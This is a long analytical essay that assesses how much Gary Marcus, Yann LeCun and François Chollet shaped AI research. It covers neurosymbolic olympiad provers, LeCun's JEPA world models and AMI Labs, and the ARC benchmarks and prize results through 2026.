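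The same article reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Combining the two is difficult because a rule either applies or it doesn't, which leaves backpropagation no slope to follow, as with the perceptron's hard thresholds. AlphaProof avoids this difficulty because reinforcement learning requires only the result of Lean's check, so no error has to be sent back through Lean.

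Other people think Marcus is claiming too much. In an online discussion of the essay *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one anonymous commenter said that counting access to Python as a win "looks like a surrender". The commenter added that by that standard, the big AI companies had been winning since 2022. The complaint is that Python sits outside the network, which works just as it did before. Marcus had sometimes asked for more than outside tools, as in his 2018 paper, which recommended building microprocessor-like operations into the networks themselves.

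Marcus was already using "hybrid" broadly in 2020, when he applied it to Google Search and to an OpenAI robot that solved a Rubik's Cube, in which an ordinary algorithm chose the moves and a neural network controlled the fingers. Belle and Marcus (2026) also call the field a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. So he didn't broaden the term to fit later events, but its breadth makes his prediction less impressive. Almost all software manipulates symbols, so he would have been right as soon as anyone connected an LLM to a useful program.

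The complaint about external tools is also much weaker for the olympiad systems. AlphaGeometry's language model learned entirely from proofs produced by a symbolic engine, and AlphaProof learned from Lean's checks of its attempted proofs. Their builders could not have trained either system this way without its symbolic part.

Marcus thought AI could not become robust without symbols. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that symbols help. During the 2024 olympiad, Google DeepMind also tried a Gemini system that worked in ordinary language, and found the results promising. A year later, both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-medal scores for models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker.

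Marcus could reply that such a model may have developed something equivalent to symbols internally. In 2020 he wrote that if a perfect neural network had parts matching those of a symbolic system, it would be a victory for symbols, whatever its designers had intended. He accepted that one without such parts would be a defeat. The test is fair in principle, but large networks are hard to analyze well enough to apply it.

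Marcus's advice about priorities has held up less well. AlphaProof's network began as a word-prediction model, and a larger language model translated its practice problems. If the field had followed his advice and worked on cognitive models instead of language models, Google DeepMind might have had a good proof checker but no system that could suggest proofs.

Mathematics also suits this kind of hybrid unusually well, because Lean can check every step. Marcus made a similar point against Sutton in 2020, saying that success in games with fixed rules is weak evidence about open-ended problems. His example was the Apollo 13 crew, who were running out of air and needed a way to fix a filter with whatever was on board. No program can certify a plan like that, or an interpretation of a news story. Computer code is in between, because a test can check that a program runs and gives the expected output,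 but not that it does what its user wanted.

### Where the builders got their ideas

Being right about what would work doesn't mean that Marcus caused anyone to build it, and the people who built the olympiad systems describe different influences. Hubert and colleagues call AlphaProof "AlphaZero-inspired". AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, mastered chess and Go by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, and AlphaProof uses one to guide a search through possible proof steps. Trinh and colleagues say that AlphaGeometry's division of labour "follows standard settings in the literature". Their example is GPT-f, an earlier language model that made suggestions for symbolic programs to complete.

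Google DeepMind's announcement credits dozens of people and thanks the contributors to Lean and its library of formal mathematics, "without whom AlphaProof wouldn't have been possible". It doesn't mention Marcus. If either paper cited him, that would be much weaker evidence of what shaped the work than these explanations are.

The dates also make it hard to credit his two papers. AlphaGo, the ancestor of AlphaZero, beat a Go champion in 2016, and Marcus listed it as a successful hybrid in his 2020 paper. He had argued for combining symbols with networks in a 2001 book, long before AlphaGo. But by then game-playing programs had been searching through moves for half a century, and researchers had been writing programs to prove geometry theorems since 1959. Marcus also named other advocates of hybrids who were active in the 1990s.

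Tool use has an equally ordinary explanation. LLMs were bad at arithmetic, which computers do very well, but they could already write code. Researchers only had to prompt a model to write a short program instead of giving a number, and then run the program. This technique is known as program-aided prompting, and it might have occurred to anyone who had seen a chatbot get a sum wrong.

Marcus would say that the lack of credit proves little, because the field was too hostile to symbols to admit using them. He noticed that OpenAI's paper on the Rubik's Cube robot used the word "neural" 13 times and never used "symbolic" or "hybrid". His suspicion is reasonable for 2019 but less convincing for the olympiad systems, since Trinh and colleagues call AlphaGeometry "neuro-symbolic" in their paper's summary, and Google DeepMind used the same word in its announcement. Neither seems to have been reluctant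 to admit using symbols, yet both traced the idea to people other than Marcus.

Marcus may have had influence that these records would miss. Yoshua Bengio, one of deep learning's founders, debated him in December 2019 and talked about letting networks pass variables by name, as some programming languages do. But Bengio had his own reasons for his interest in the problem, and he expected networks to achieve something like symbolic computation by different means. Marcus's years of public argument may also have helped keep hybrid systems respectable among students and funders while most of the money went elsewhere.

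The olympiad systems and tool use both came after Marcus's diagnosis, but their origins are well documented or obvious and don't involve him. Both would probably have appeared at about the same time if he had never written about AI. Marcus urged builders in his papers to combine learning with symbols, which the makers of AlphaGo had already done. Google DeepMind still had to work out how to get 80 million formal problems to practise on and how to choose among infinitely many possible steps in a proof, which his papers didn't explain.

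## LeCun's world models, from a position paper to a company

Unlike Marcus, LeCun had a large laboratory that could build what he proposed. In February 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, the company published an outline of his plan for human-level AI. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the company usually shared research once it was complete, but it shared this plan before anyone had built it, hoping to start a discussion and find collaborators. The full version followed in June. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, called it a position paper and claimed no priority for its ideas. Other people had proposed almost all of them in some form, and he contributed a plan for fitting them together.

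### Why predicting words wasn't enough

LeCun started from how quickly people learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, whereas a self-driving system may need thousands of trials just to learn that taking a bend too fast can make the car skid. The teenager already knows roughly how heavy things move, so they can predict the skid without experiencing it. LeCun thinks people and animals gain this knowledge mostly by watching, and that much of it is never written down. If so, a system trained only on text would have a shallow version of it.

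LeCun doubted that larger LLMs would solve the problem, partly because of how they handle uncertainty. An LLM gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which works for perhaps 100,000 items. A colour video frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values. If each can take 256 levels, the number of possible frames has about 473,000 digits, and no network can list a probability for each. Video generators avoid this by producing one plausible continuation instead of scoring them all. LeCun objects that they must still fill in a lot of detail that doesn't matter.

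In 2022, LeCun also argued that LLMs can't search for the best course of action, and that giving one a new goal while it runs is "essentially impossible". These claims have held up poorly, because people now give LLM agents goals in plain language, and the agents write out plans and revise them. LeCun could reply with a narrower objection, that these agents compare descriptions of plans and can't reliably predict what each plan would do in the physical world.

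### A machine in six parts

LeCun's proposed machine has six modules. Suppose it is driving a car towards a junction. The perception module estimates where the car is and what surrounds it. The actor proposes movements of the wheel and pedals, and the world model predicts where they would lead. The cost module gives each predicted outcome a number, which LeCun calls energy, with high numbers for bad outcomes. The designers fix part of this module permanently, for example by assigning high energy to damage, while another part learns to predict energy further ahead. A short-term memory records states and their energy, and the configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

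The actor searches for the movements with the lowest predicted cost, carries out the first, and starts again from the new situation. LeCun wanted every module to be differentiable, which would let the machine calculate how a small change in a movement would alter the final cost. It could then use this to improve a plan, much as backpropagation improves a network's weights.

LeCun also wanted world models at several levels, because people don't plan a journey to work as a sequence of muscle movements. The top level would make long-range predictions in vague terms, such as reaching the station and catching a train. The levels below would break each of these steps into smaller ones, down to the movements of muscles or motors.

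LeCun acknowledged that he hadn't specified the internal design of the modules. He called the configurator the most mysterious of them, because it has to find the right sequence of subgoals and he couldn't say how. In ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he compared himself to someone explaining the principles of rocketry: "I can't give you the details of how we build rockets."

In the LessWrong comments on *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, one reader called the paper a "concrete, practical path" to building AGI and was surprised that so few people were discussing it. The same page includes a warning that obvious choices for the cost module, such as making human pain a cost, could lead directly to catastrophe in a sufficiently advanced system. LeCun's own, more modest description of the paper seems more accurate. He had published a design with only one fairly detailed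 part, the method by which the world model learns.

### Predicting a summary instead of the pixels

LeCun called this method the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding, or representation, is a list of numbers that a network computes from an input such as a picture. Researchers train a JEPA on pairs of related inputs, x and y. For instance, x might be a video clip with some regions blanked out, and y the complete clip. One network, an encoder, turns x into a representation, and a second encoder does the same for y. A third network, the predictor, estimates the representation of y from that of x, so the system doesn't have to generate the missing pixels. Training aims to reduce a number called the loss, which here is the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one.

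Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, give the loss for the version that Meta tested on robots. In slightly simplified notation, it is

loss = ‖P(m, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

E encodes the incomplete clip, Ē encodes the complete one, and P is the predictor. m marks where the missing regions are, and sg stands for "stop-gradient", which helps prevent a failure described below. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and target lists. If the prediction is (1, 0, 7) and the target is (2, 0, 5), the loss is 1 + 0 + 2, or 3.

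A JEPA can learn to ignore details that nobody could predict. If a ball rolls across a lawn, a network that has to reproduce the pixels is penalized for every blade of grass it gets wrong. A JEPA can learn a representation that records the ball's path and omits the grass.

But the encoders can omit too much. If they output (0, 0, 0) for every clip, and the predictor always predicts (0, 0, 0), the loss is zero. More generally, if E(x) = Ē(y) = c for all inputs and P always returns c, then

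loss = ‖c − c‖₁ = 0.

A network that predicts its own representation of a video can reach the lowest possible loss by giving every input the same representation, which then contains no information about the video. LeCun calls this failure collapse. A network that makes a single prediction of the actual pixels can't collapse this way, because it can't change the pixels to match its prediction.

In 2022 LeCun favoured a remedy called VICReg, which adds two penalties to the loss. The first applies when any number in the representation varies too little from clip to clip, as it would if the encoder produced (0, 0, 0) for every clip. The encoder could avoid that penalty and still produce the same number in every position, with (4, 4, 4) for one clip and (9, 9, 9) for the next. The second penalty therefore applies when the numbers rise and fall together, which encourages each one to carry different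 information.

Assran and colleagues chose a different remedy for V-JEPA 2. The stop-gradient makes training treat the target as fixed, so training can't move it towards the prediction. The target's encoder, Ē, changes only by slowly following E. After each training step, a weight in Ē might become 99.9 percent of its old value plus 0.1 percent of the matching weight in E. This makes collapse unlikely in practice but doesn't rule it out, because the constant answer would still have a loss of zero. The remedy closely resembles BYOL, which DeepMind researchers published in 2020. LeCun had recommended a different family of methods.

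The V-JEPA 2 loss also lacks a variable, z, that LeCun thought important because it lets the predictor represent several possible futures. Without it, the network makes only one prediction. When a car approaches a fork in the road, for example, watching it can't determine whether it will go left or right. In LeCun's design, z might be 0 for left and 1 for right, so the predictor can represent both. Designers have to restrict how much information z can hold, because otherwise the predictor could copy the answer from z and ignore x, which is another kind of collapse.

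### From video to robot arms

Meta's researchers first tried the idea on still images, in a 2023 system called I-JEPA. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, it needed substantially less computing power than methods that reconstruct hidden pixels or learn by contrasting matched and mismatched examples. V-JEPA followed in 2024, trained on about 2 million video clips to predict their hidden regions.

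V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, was trained on 22 million samples and over a million hours of video. Assran and colleagues measured how much each change to the training improved average accuracy on six tests of recognising actions and objects. Using eleven times as many videos added 1.0 percentage point, a larger network 1.5, and longer training 0.8. Longer, higher-resolution clips brought the total gain to 4.0 points.

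LeCun's group therefore got much of its progress from scaling, although it scaled something other than text prediction. His original problem was how to make machines learn as efficiently as people, and a system that trains on a century of video hasn't solved it.

V-JEPA 2 was good at anticipating what people would do. Assran and colleagues gave it video of someone cooking and allowed it five guesses at the action that would begin one second later. After they trained a small additional network for this test, V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7 percent. The previous best system, PlausiVL, which is built around an LLM and has 8 billion adjustable numbers, scored 27.6 percent. Even the smallest V-JEPA 2 encoder, with 300 million, scored 32.7 percent. This is some of the most direct evidence for LeCun's view that predicting video teaches a network things that language doesn't. But all the test videos came from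 kitchens, and accuracy fell when the system had to predict further ahead.

For the robot tests, they left the encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. The new version, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts how the scene's representation will change if the arm makes a given movement. A person supplies a picture of the goal. The program generates 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each, and keeps those whose results are closest to the representation of the goal picture. It then generates another 800 similar to those. After ten rounds, the arm makes the movement the search has settled on, the camera records the new scene, and the program plans again.

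Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with two other models. Octo learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Cosmos is Nvidia's video generator, which they adapted to plan the same way as V-JEPA 2-AC. They tested all three in a laboratory that didn't appear in the robot training videos, with ten attempts at each task.

| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
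| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 0% | 50% |

In a second laboratory, V-JEPA 2-AC placed both the cup and the box in 80 percent of attempts. It took 16 seconds to choose a movement, while Cosmos took 4 minutes and considered only a tenth as many candidates, so V-JEPA 2-AC was about 150 times faster per candidate. Some of the difference must come from the size of the Cosmos model, which has 7 billion adjustable numbers. But a planner has to make thousands of predictions for every movement, so a method that doesn't generate video has an obvious advantage.

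These results are encouraging, but the comparison has weaknesses. Assran and colleagues ran their rivals' systems themselves, and as far as they knew, nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before, so a team that specialised in it might have got better results. With only ten attempts per task, one lucky grasp changes a score by ten points. Oddly, the arm succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, so the scores may depend heavily on how the researchers set up each task.

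The researchers also helped the arm. For picking and placing, they gave it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the finished result, so people did the work LeCun wanted the higher levels of the machine to do. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that small errors accumulate when the model predicts many steps ahead, and that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

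More recent work has taken up some of these problems. In late May 2026, researchers in LeCun's circle released preprints that, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), "prove the JEPA target and show current models stay brittle". If that is accurate, the proof might show that an ideally trained JEPA would learn the right things, even though current models still fail when conditions change. The maze-solving planner of October 2026 plans at more than one level, as LeCun had proposed, though a maze is much simpler than a journey to work.

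### LeCun leaves Meta

While his colleagues were building V-JEPA 2, LeCun gave the Paris talk, transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, in which he advised researchers not to work on LLMs. Nobody seems to have counted how many followed this advice. It could be sensible for students even if he is wrong about LLMs, since they can't match a large company's computing power and may find more to discover elsewhere.

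Some people reached a similar conclusion from their own work. Computer scientist Louis Castricato was in his eighth year of studying LLMs when he started to feel he was hitting a dead end, according to the Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). LeCun may have encouraged that feeling, but Castricato's own experience could be enough to explain it.

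LeCun left Meta in November 2025. According to the encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, he argued that Meta and the other leading companies would eventually reach a dead end because they focused single-mindedly on LLMs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he was still making this case at a conference the following July.

His new company, AMI Labs, raised money quickly. Its *Official launch* (2026), dated 10 March, gives the amount as $1.03 billion, or about €890 million. Five investment firms, including Jeff Bezos's, led the round, and Nvidia, Toyota's venture fund and the Singaporean state investor Temasek also took part. The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* calls it Europe's largest ever seed round (a company's first major funding). The article puts the company's value before the investment at $3.5 billion,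 which would give the new investors about 23 percent of it.

AMI had about a dozen people at the time, so it had raised roughly $86 million per employee. IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026) reports that AMI planned to employ 50 people within six months.

### Whether anyone else changed course

LeCun's clearest influence was on his own laboratory. The V-JEPA 2 paper, which he co-wrote with Michael Rabbat and others, cites his 2022 paper in its first sentence. Rabbat later co-founded AMI Labs. Meta probably wouldn't have put so much work into JEPA without LeCun, but he didn't need to publish for that to happen. As the company's chief AI scientist, he could have explained his ideas to the same people in a meeting.

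Even with that position and Meta's computers, the work was slow. Three years after the position paper, his group had a robot arm that could usually move a cup if someone showed it pictures of the intermediate stages. The group had built an encoder, a predictor, a simple cost function and a search procedure, but no configurator and no hierarchy. Other laboratories that read the paper would have had to do most of this work too, without LeCun to consult.

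World models also have a long history outside LeCun's work. LeCun traces the idea in psychology to Kenneth Craik in 1943, and notes that control engineers have used models to predict the results of actions since the 1950s. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained agents to play simple video games using a learned model of the game. Danijar Hafner and his colleagues then developed the Dreamer agents, which practise in situations predicted by their own world model. LeCun cites a related 2022 system of Hafner's that already had a hierarchical world model.

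Google DeepMind's Genie, which learns from video to generate scenes that a user can control, appeared in 2024, after LeCun's paper. But Genie generates images, which LeCun wanted to avoid, so at most it follows his diagnosis, not his design. LeCun's group had been trying to predict video since about 2015, but researchers would have been building world models in the 2020s even if he had never written the position paper.

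World Labs, the start-up founded by Fei-Fei Li, also takes a different approach from LeCun's. According to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, its method generates a complete three-dimensional scene, made of millions of tiny particles, from a picture or a description. World Labs had also raised about a billion dollars by March 2026. Its investors are backing the belief that AI needs to understand physical space, without accepting LeCun's argument about how it should learn to do so.

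No leading LLM developer seems to have changed course because of LeCun. Meta, which employed him for about twelve years, had the best opportunity, and he left because it hadn't changed course. The Decoder reports that Meta didn't invest in AMI, though it was expected to work with the company. Nvidia did invest, but it also makes Cosmos and sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry, so its investment is weak evidence that it doubts LLMs.

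LLM developers might adopt JEPA without agreeing with LeCun. Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model so that the combined system could answer questions about videos. It scored 84.0 percent on one test of perception, the best result at the time for a system of its size. A company could use the encoder this way to improve its LLM's visual perception, and LeCun's work would then have strengthened the approach he wanted people to abandon.

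Among researchers, JEPA has spread as papers and code. Meta released the code for V-JEPA 2 and trained it on publicly available videos so that others could reproduce the results, and *World Models* treats JEPA as a paradigm of its own. Among companies and investors, LeCun's diagnosis has probably spread further than his method. When AMI announced its funding in March 2026, its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that "world models" would be the next buzzword. Within six months, he said in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, every company would be using the term to raise money. He was joking, at least in part, but a company can quickly adopt the phrase without committing to JEPA.

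AMI argues publicly against LLMs but says little about its commercial plans. On 16 September 2026, LeCun repeated his case against LLMs and for JEPA to a full lecture hall at Sciences Po in Paris, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). That same month, Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reported that Rabbat had declined to discuss AMI's products or timetable. The head of a company that supplies data for world models said he didn't know which projects the data was for. Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that these companies keep quiet because revealing their markets too early could let competitors copy them or reach those markets first. AMI apparently thinks rivals could use its commercial plans, but doesn't mind if they hear its criticism of LLMs.

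## Chollet's benchmark and prize: the strongest case for influence

Chollet published a test along with his argument, which makes his influence easier to trace than that of Marcus or LeCun. Since 2020, thousands of researchers have entered his contests to raise their scores on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), his collection of grid puzzles, and they were plainly working on the problem he set. His influence on the large laboratories is much less clear, although their models have also gone from failing his tests to passing most of them.

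### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that a high score at chess or a video game reveals little about how intelligent a system is, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and proposed measuring that. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes his distinction between "intelligence, which is a process", and skill, which the process produces.

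The full definition relies on a branch of mathematics that measures information by the length of computer programs. *ARCLE* (2024), which describes a training environment for ARC, summarises how its parts fit together. A system counts as more intelligent if it can handle tasks further from what it has seen, and less intelligent if it needed more prior knowledge or experience to do so. For systems that reach the same level of skill, the idea is roughly

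efficiency = difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two programs learn a new game equally well, and the game's difficulty is 100 units for both. One program starts with 40 units of relevant knowledge and needs 10 units of experience, so its efficiency is 100 ÷ (40 + 10), or 2. The other starts with 4,000 units of knowledge and needs 1,000 units of experience, so its efficiency is 0.02. By this measure, the first program learns a hundred times as efficiently.

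Nobody can do this calculation for an LLM, because nobody knows how to count the relevant knowledge in its training text. ARC is a practical substitute. Chollet tried to design puzzles that require little knowledge beyond what people are born with, such as the idea that the world contains objects. Each puzzle also follows its own rule, so memorising old rules shouldn't help much with new puzzles.

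### One puzzle, and many programs

An ARC task has two to five pairs of example grids and a test grid. Here is a made-up task on three-by-three grids. In one example, a red square starts in the top left corner and ends up in the bottom left corner. In another, the middle column of the input has a blue square at the top and a green one directly below it. In the output, the green square is at the bottom and the blue one is directly above it. The test grid has a yellow square at the top of the right column and a red one at the bottom.

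Most people would say that the squares fall, so the yellow one should land on the red one, in the middle row. Other rules fit only some of the examples. "Move every square down two places" works for the first but would push the green square off the grid in the second. The solver also has to fill in every cell of the answer. ARC uses ten colours, including the background, so a nine-cell grid has a billion possible answers and a random guess will almost never be right.

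Chollet thinks of the rule as a short program. Here, the program would stack the coloured squares in each column from the bottom, keeping them in order.

He and Knoop wanted a neural network to guide the search for such a program because it could greatly reduce the number of programs to test. If a programming language has 100 operations and the rule takes five of them, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, possible programs. A network given the falling squares might narrow each choice to four plausible operations, such as sorting or moving, and exclude those that change colours. That leaves 4⁵, or 1,024, programs, which a computer can test almost at once. But if the network wrongly excludes an operation the program needs, the search can't succeed.

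### Slow progress until 2024

Symbolic methods dominated from 2020 to 2022, according to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which combines an LLM with an evolutionary search for programs. The early entrants wrote a library of operations and had a computer try combinations up to a certain length, without much to guide the search. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) puts the scores before 2024 at roughly 20 to 30 percent.

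In 2023, Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman entered a different kind of system, a transformer that they kept training during the test, separately for each puzzle. This is called test-time training. If a puzzle has three examples, the program hides the output of one and trains the network to produce it, using the other two as a guide. Repeating this for each example gives three practice problems. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each problem, or 24 in all, and swapping the colours gives many more. The network trains on these before attempting the real question.

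The ARC Prize opened in June 2024, with a grand prize for scoring 85 percent. Entrants had to work within a limit on computing power. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report on the first contest, counts 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries.

A team called the ARChitects reached 53.5 percent, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). They trained an LLM to write grids as text, then trained it again on each puzzle's examples. Their program explored answers to which the model assigned a high probability and abandoned a partial answer once its probability fell too low. It then checked the remaining candidates on rotated and reflected versions of the puzzle, on the principle that a correct answer should still have a high probability.

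Chollet had said that LLMs fail because they can't adapt to a new task, and the entrants raised their scores by making LLMs adapt, which supports his diagnosis. But the organisers claim only to have popularised this method, test-time training, which they first saw in Cole and Osman's work, and the general idea is much older than ARC. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), which won second place in the 2024 contest's paper awards, traces the idea to 1992 research on local learning and cites its use on image classifiers in 2020.

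### OpenAI's o3 and the training tasks

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75 percent on the original puzzles, which The Decoder's *the arc benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless ai optimization* calls a major turning point. It was a reasoning model, an LLM trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Its score wasn't directly comparable with the contest scores, because OpenAI could use far more computing power than entrants were allowed. Others have since cut the cost. Poetiq, a company that builds software around other developers' models, claims over 40 percent on the same benchmark for less than a cent per puzzle.

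OpenAI had also trained the model on some of ARC's public puzzles, and people disagreed about how much this mattered. ARC is meant to test how a system handles unfamiliar problems, and a model that has practised on similar puzzles has an advantage over a person seeing one for the first time. But Chollet had published those puzzles for training, the contest's entrants used them too, and the test used hidden puzzles with other rules. The score was therefore legitimate, but it was weaker evidence that o3 could adapt to a new kind of problem than a score from a similar model that had never seen ARC would have been.

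The problem continued after o3. A summary of ARC Prize's own analysis, *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), reports that models used ARC's colour scheme correctly without being told what it was. ARC's files store colours as digits, so a model that correctly matches digits to colours was probably trained on a lot of ARC data.

Chollet accepted the result as a real change, and made his remark about "non-zero fluid intelligence" within weeks of it.

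### Very small networks

Some entrants took his definition more literally and tried to get as much as possible from very little training. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025, worth $50,000, to Jolicoeur-Martineau for work on what she called tiny recursive networks. Such a network starts with a draft answer and some internal notes, revises both, and then takes the results as input and revises them again. This reuse lets it do many steps of processing with few adjustable numbers. Her network had 7 million of them and scored 7.8 percent on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of the benchmark released in 2025.

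*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44 percent of the original version's public puzzles, about as many as the recursive networks. These systems learn from ARC puzzles and almost nothing else, so by Chollet's definition they might deserve more credit than a higher-scoring LLM trained on much of the internet. However, his definition also considers the range of tasks a system can learn, and these systems can only do ARC puzzles.

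### ARC-AGI-2 lasted less than two years

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 have the same format as the old ones but are much harder for machines. People manage them fairly well. IntuitionLabs, a software company, reports that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, and a puzzle took about 2.3 minutes on average. At first, the best methods from the 2024 contest scored in the low single digits, and leading LLMs did little better.

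Two researchers at the chip company NVIDIA won the 2025 contest with 24.03 percent, at a cost of about 20 cents per puzzle. ARC Prize says they built on the ARChitects' system from the year before, which they could do because its code was public. They also trained their model on 3.26 million practice samples, many of them from synthetic puzzles. Chollet had warned in 2019 that developers with unlimited training data could give a system skill without the ability to learn from a few examples. His benchmark was meant to test that ability, but it still rewarded training on large amounts of data.

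In March 2026, the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reported that LLMs scored over 90 percent on many tests of knowledge but under 20 percent on ARC-AGI-2. It concluded that broad knowledge and the ability to reason about new problems are quite separate. The gap in scores had closed by July, when Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's new model scored over 90 percent on both the original ARC and ARC-AGI-2.

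The contest entrants were only a few months behind. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85 percent. Yi-Chia Chen won the grand prize, which nobody had won before, with a system that scored 91.25 percent. According to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the Austrian initiative that supported her, the system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

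### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of simple games with no stated rules or goal, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People had solved all 135 games.

The scoring is closer to Chollet's definition than a plain count of correct answers would be. It compares the number of actions an AI needs to finish a level with the number a good first-time human player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of a level that takes the person 10 actions and the AI 100. The AI scores (10/100)², or 1 percent. If it took 20 actions, it would score 25 percent, and it can't score more than 100 percent however few actions it takes. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to do well by trying everything. It also means a good performance can get a middling score. A system that finished every level with 26 percent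 more actions than the person would score only about 63 percent.

At the launch, every leading model scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By December, the best score under ARC Prize's standard conditions was 81.2 percent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's settings | Source |
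|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – | The Decoder |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% | The Decoder |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | The Decoder |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

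The two columns of scores differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The developers' settings also preserve its reasoning between moves and condense long histories instead of cutting them off. A person who forgot most of their thinking after every move would also do badly at an unfamiliar game, so the large difference in scores partly reflects memory. The standard column is still fairer for comparing companies.

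The scores count the actions a model takes within a game but not the data it trained on beforehand, which is an important part of Chollet's definition. A company could train a model on a million similar games, and the higher score would be treated as efficient learning. Success on a familiar game may not carry over to a new one. In an experiment at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used software designed by hand for one known game and scored 97.1 percent on that game but zero on one it hadn't seen. ARC Prize keeps its official test games hidden for this reason, but companies can still build similar ones.

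### The people who entered the contest

Chollet's influence on the entrants passes every part of the test of redirection. Their work came after his, they entered a contest named after his benchmark, and they wouldn't have designed systems for coloured grids if he hadn't made the puzzles. The number of teams stayed nearly the same in 2025, at 1,455. In 2026, ARC Prize ran separate contests for its two newest benchmarks. The ARC-AGI-2 contest had 3,543 teams and the ARC-AGI-3 contest had 4,923, though some teams entered both.

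It's harder to say what they would have done otherwise. Some were already interested in his question. Vakde writes that he considers learning from few examples the most important problem in AI, and that he chose ARC because studying the problem with it takes few resources. He would probably have worked on the problem with another benchmark. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a system without any neural network "to discover what deep learning is missing", which is nearly the same as Chollet's question.

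The 2025 winners, by contrast, enter contests professionally. NVIDIA describes them as members of its team of Kaggle Grandmasters, a title that the contest website Kaggle gives to its most successful competitors. Without the ARC Prize they might well have spent those months on another company's data problem, so Chollet did redirect them. But their method doesn't suggest that they shared his views about intelligence.

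### What the laboratories were already doing

There is less evidence about large laboratories. In its 2024 report, ARC Prize wrote that several big companies had begun internal work on ARC. The organisers were in a position to hear about such projects, but they also had a reason to think them important, and they didn't say what the companies were building.

No developer of a leading reasoning model seems to have credited Chollet with the idea, which has other well-known origins. By 2022, researchers had found that LLMs do better at arithmetic when prompted to work step by step. Developers then trained models to reason this way without being asked, often on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, only three months after the ARC Prize began. The benchmark was five years old by then, so somebody at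 OpenAI could have had it in mind much earlier. But OpenAI also sells programming assistants, which gave it plenty of other reasons to want a model that reasons well.

When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI looked for a fault in the test. A laboratory that accepted Chollet's diagnosis might have looked for a missing ability in the model instead. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI writes that it was "puzzled" by the result, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. It found that the official software was discarding the model's reasoning after every action. Turning on two existing settings raised the score from 7.8 to 38.3 percent.

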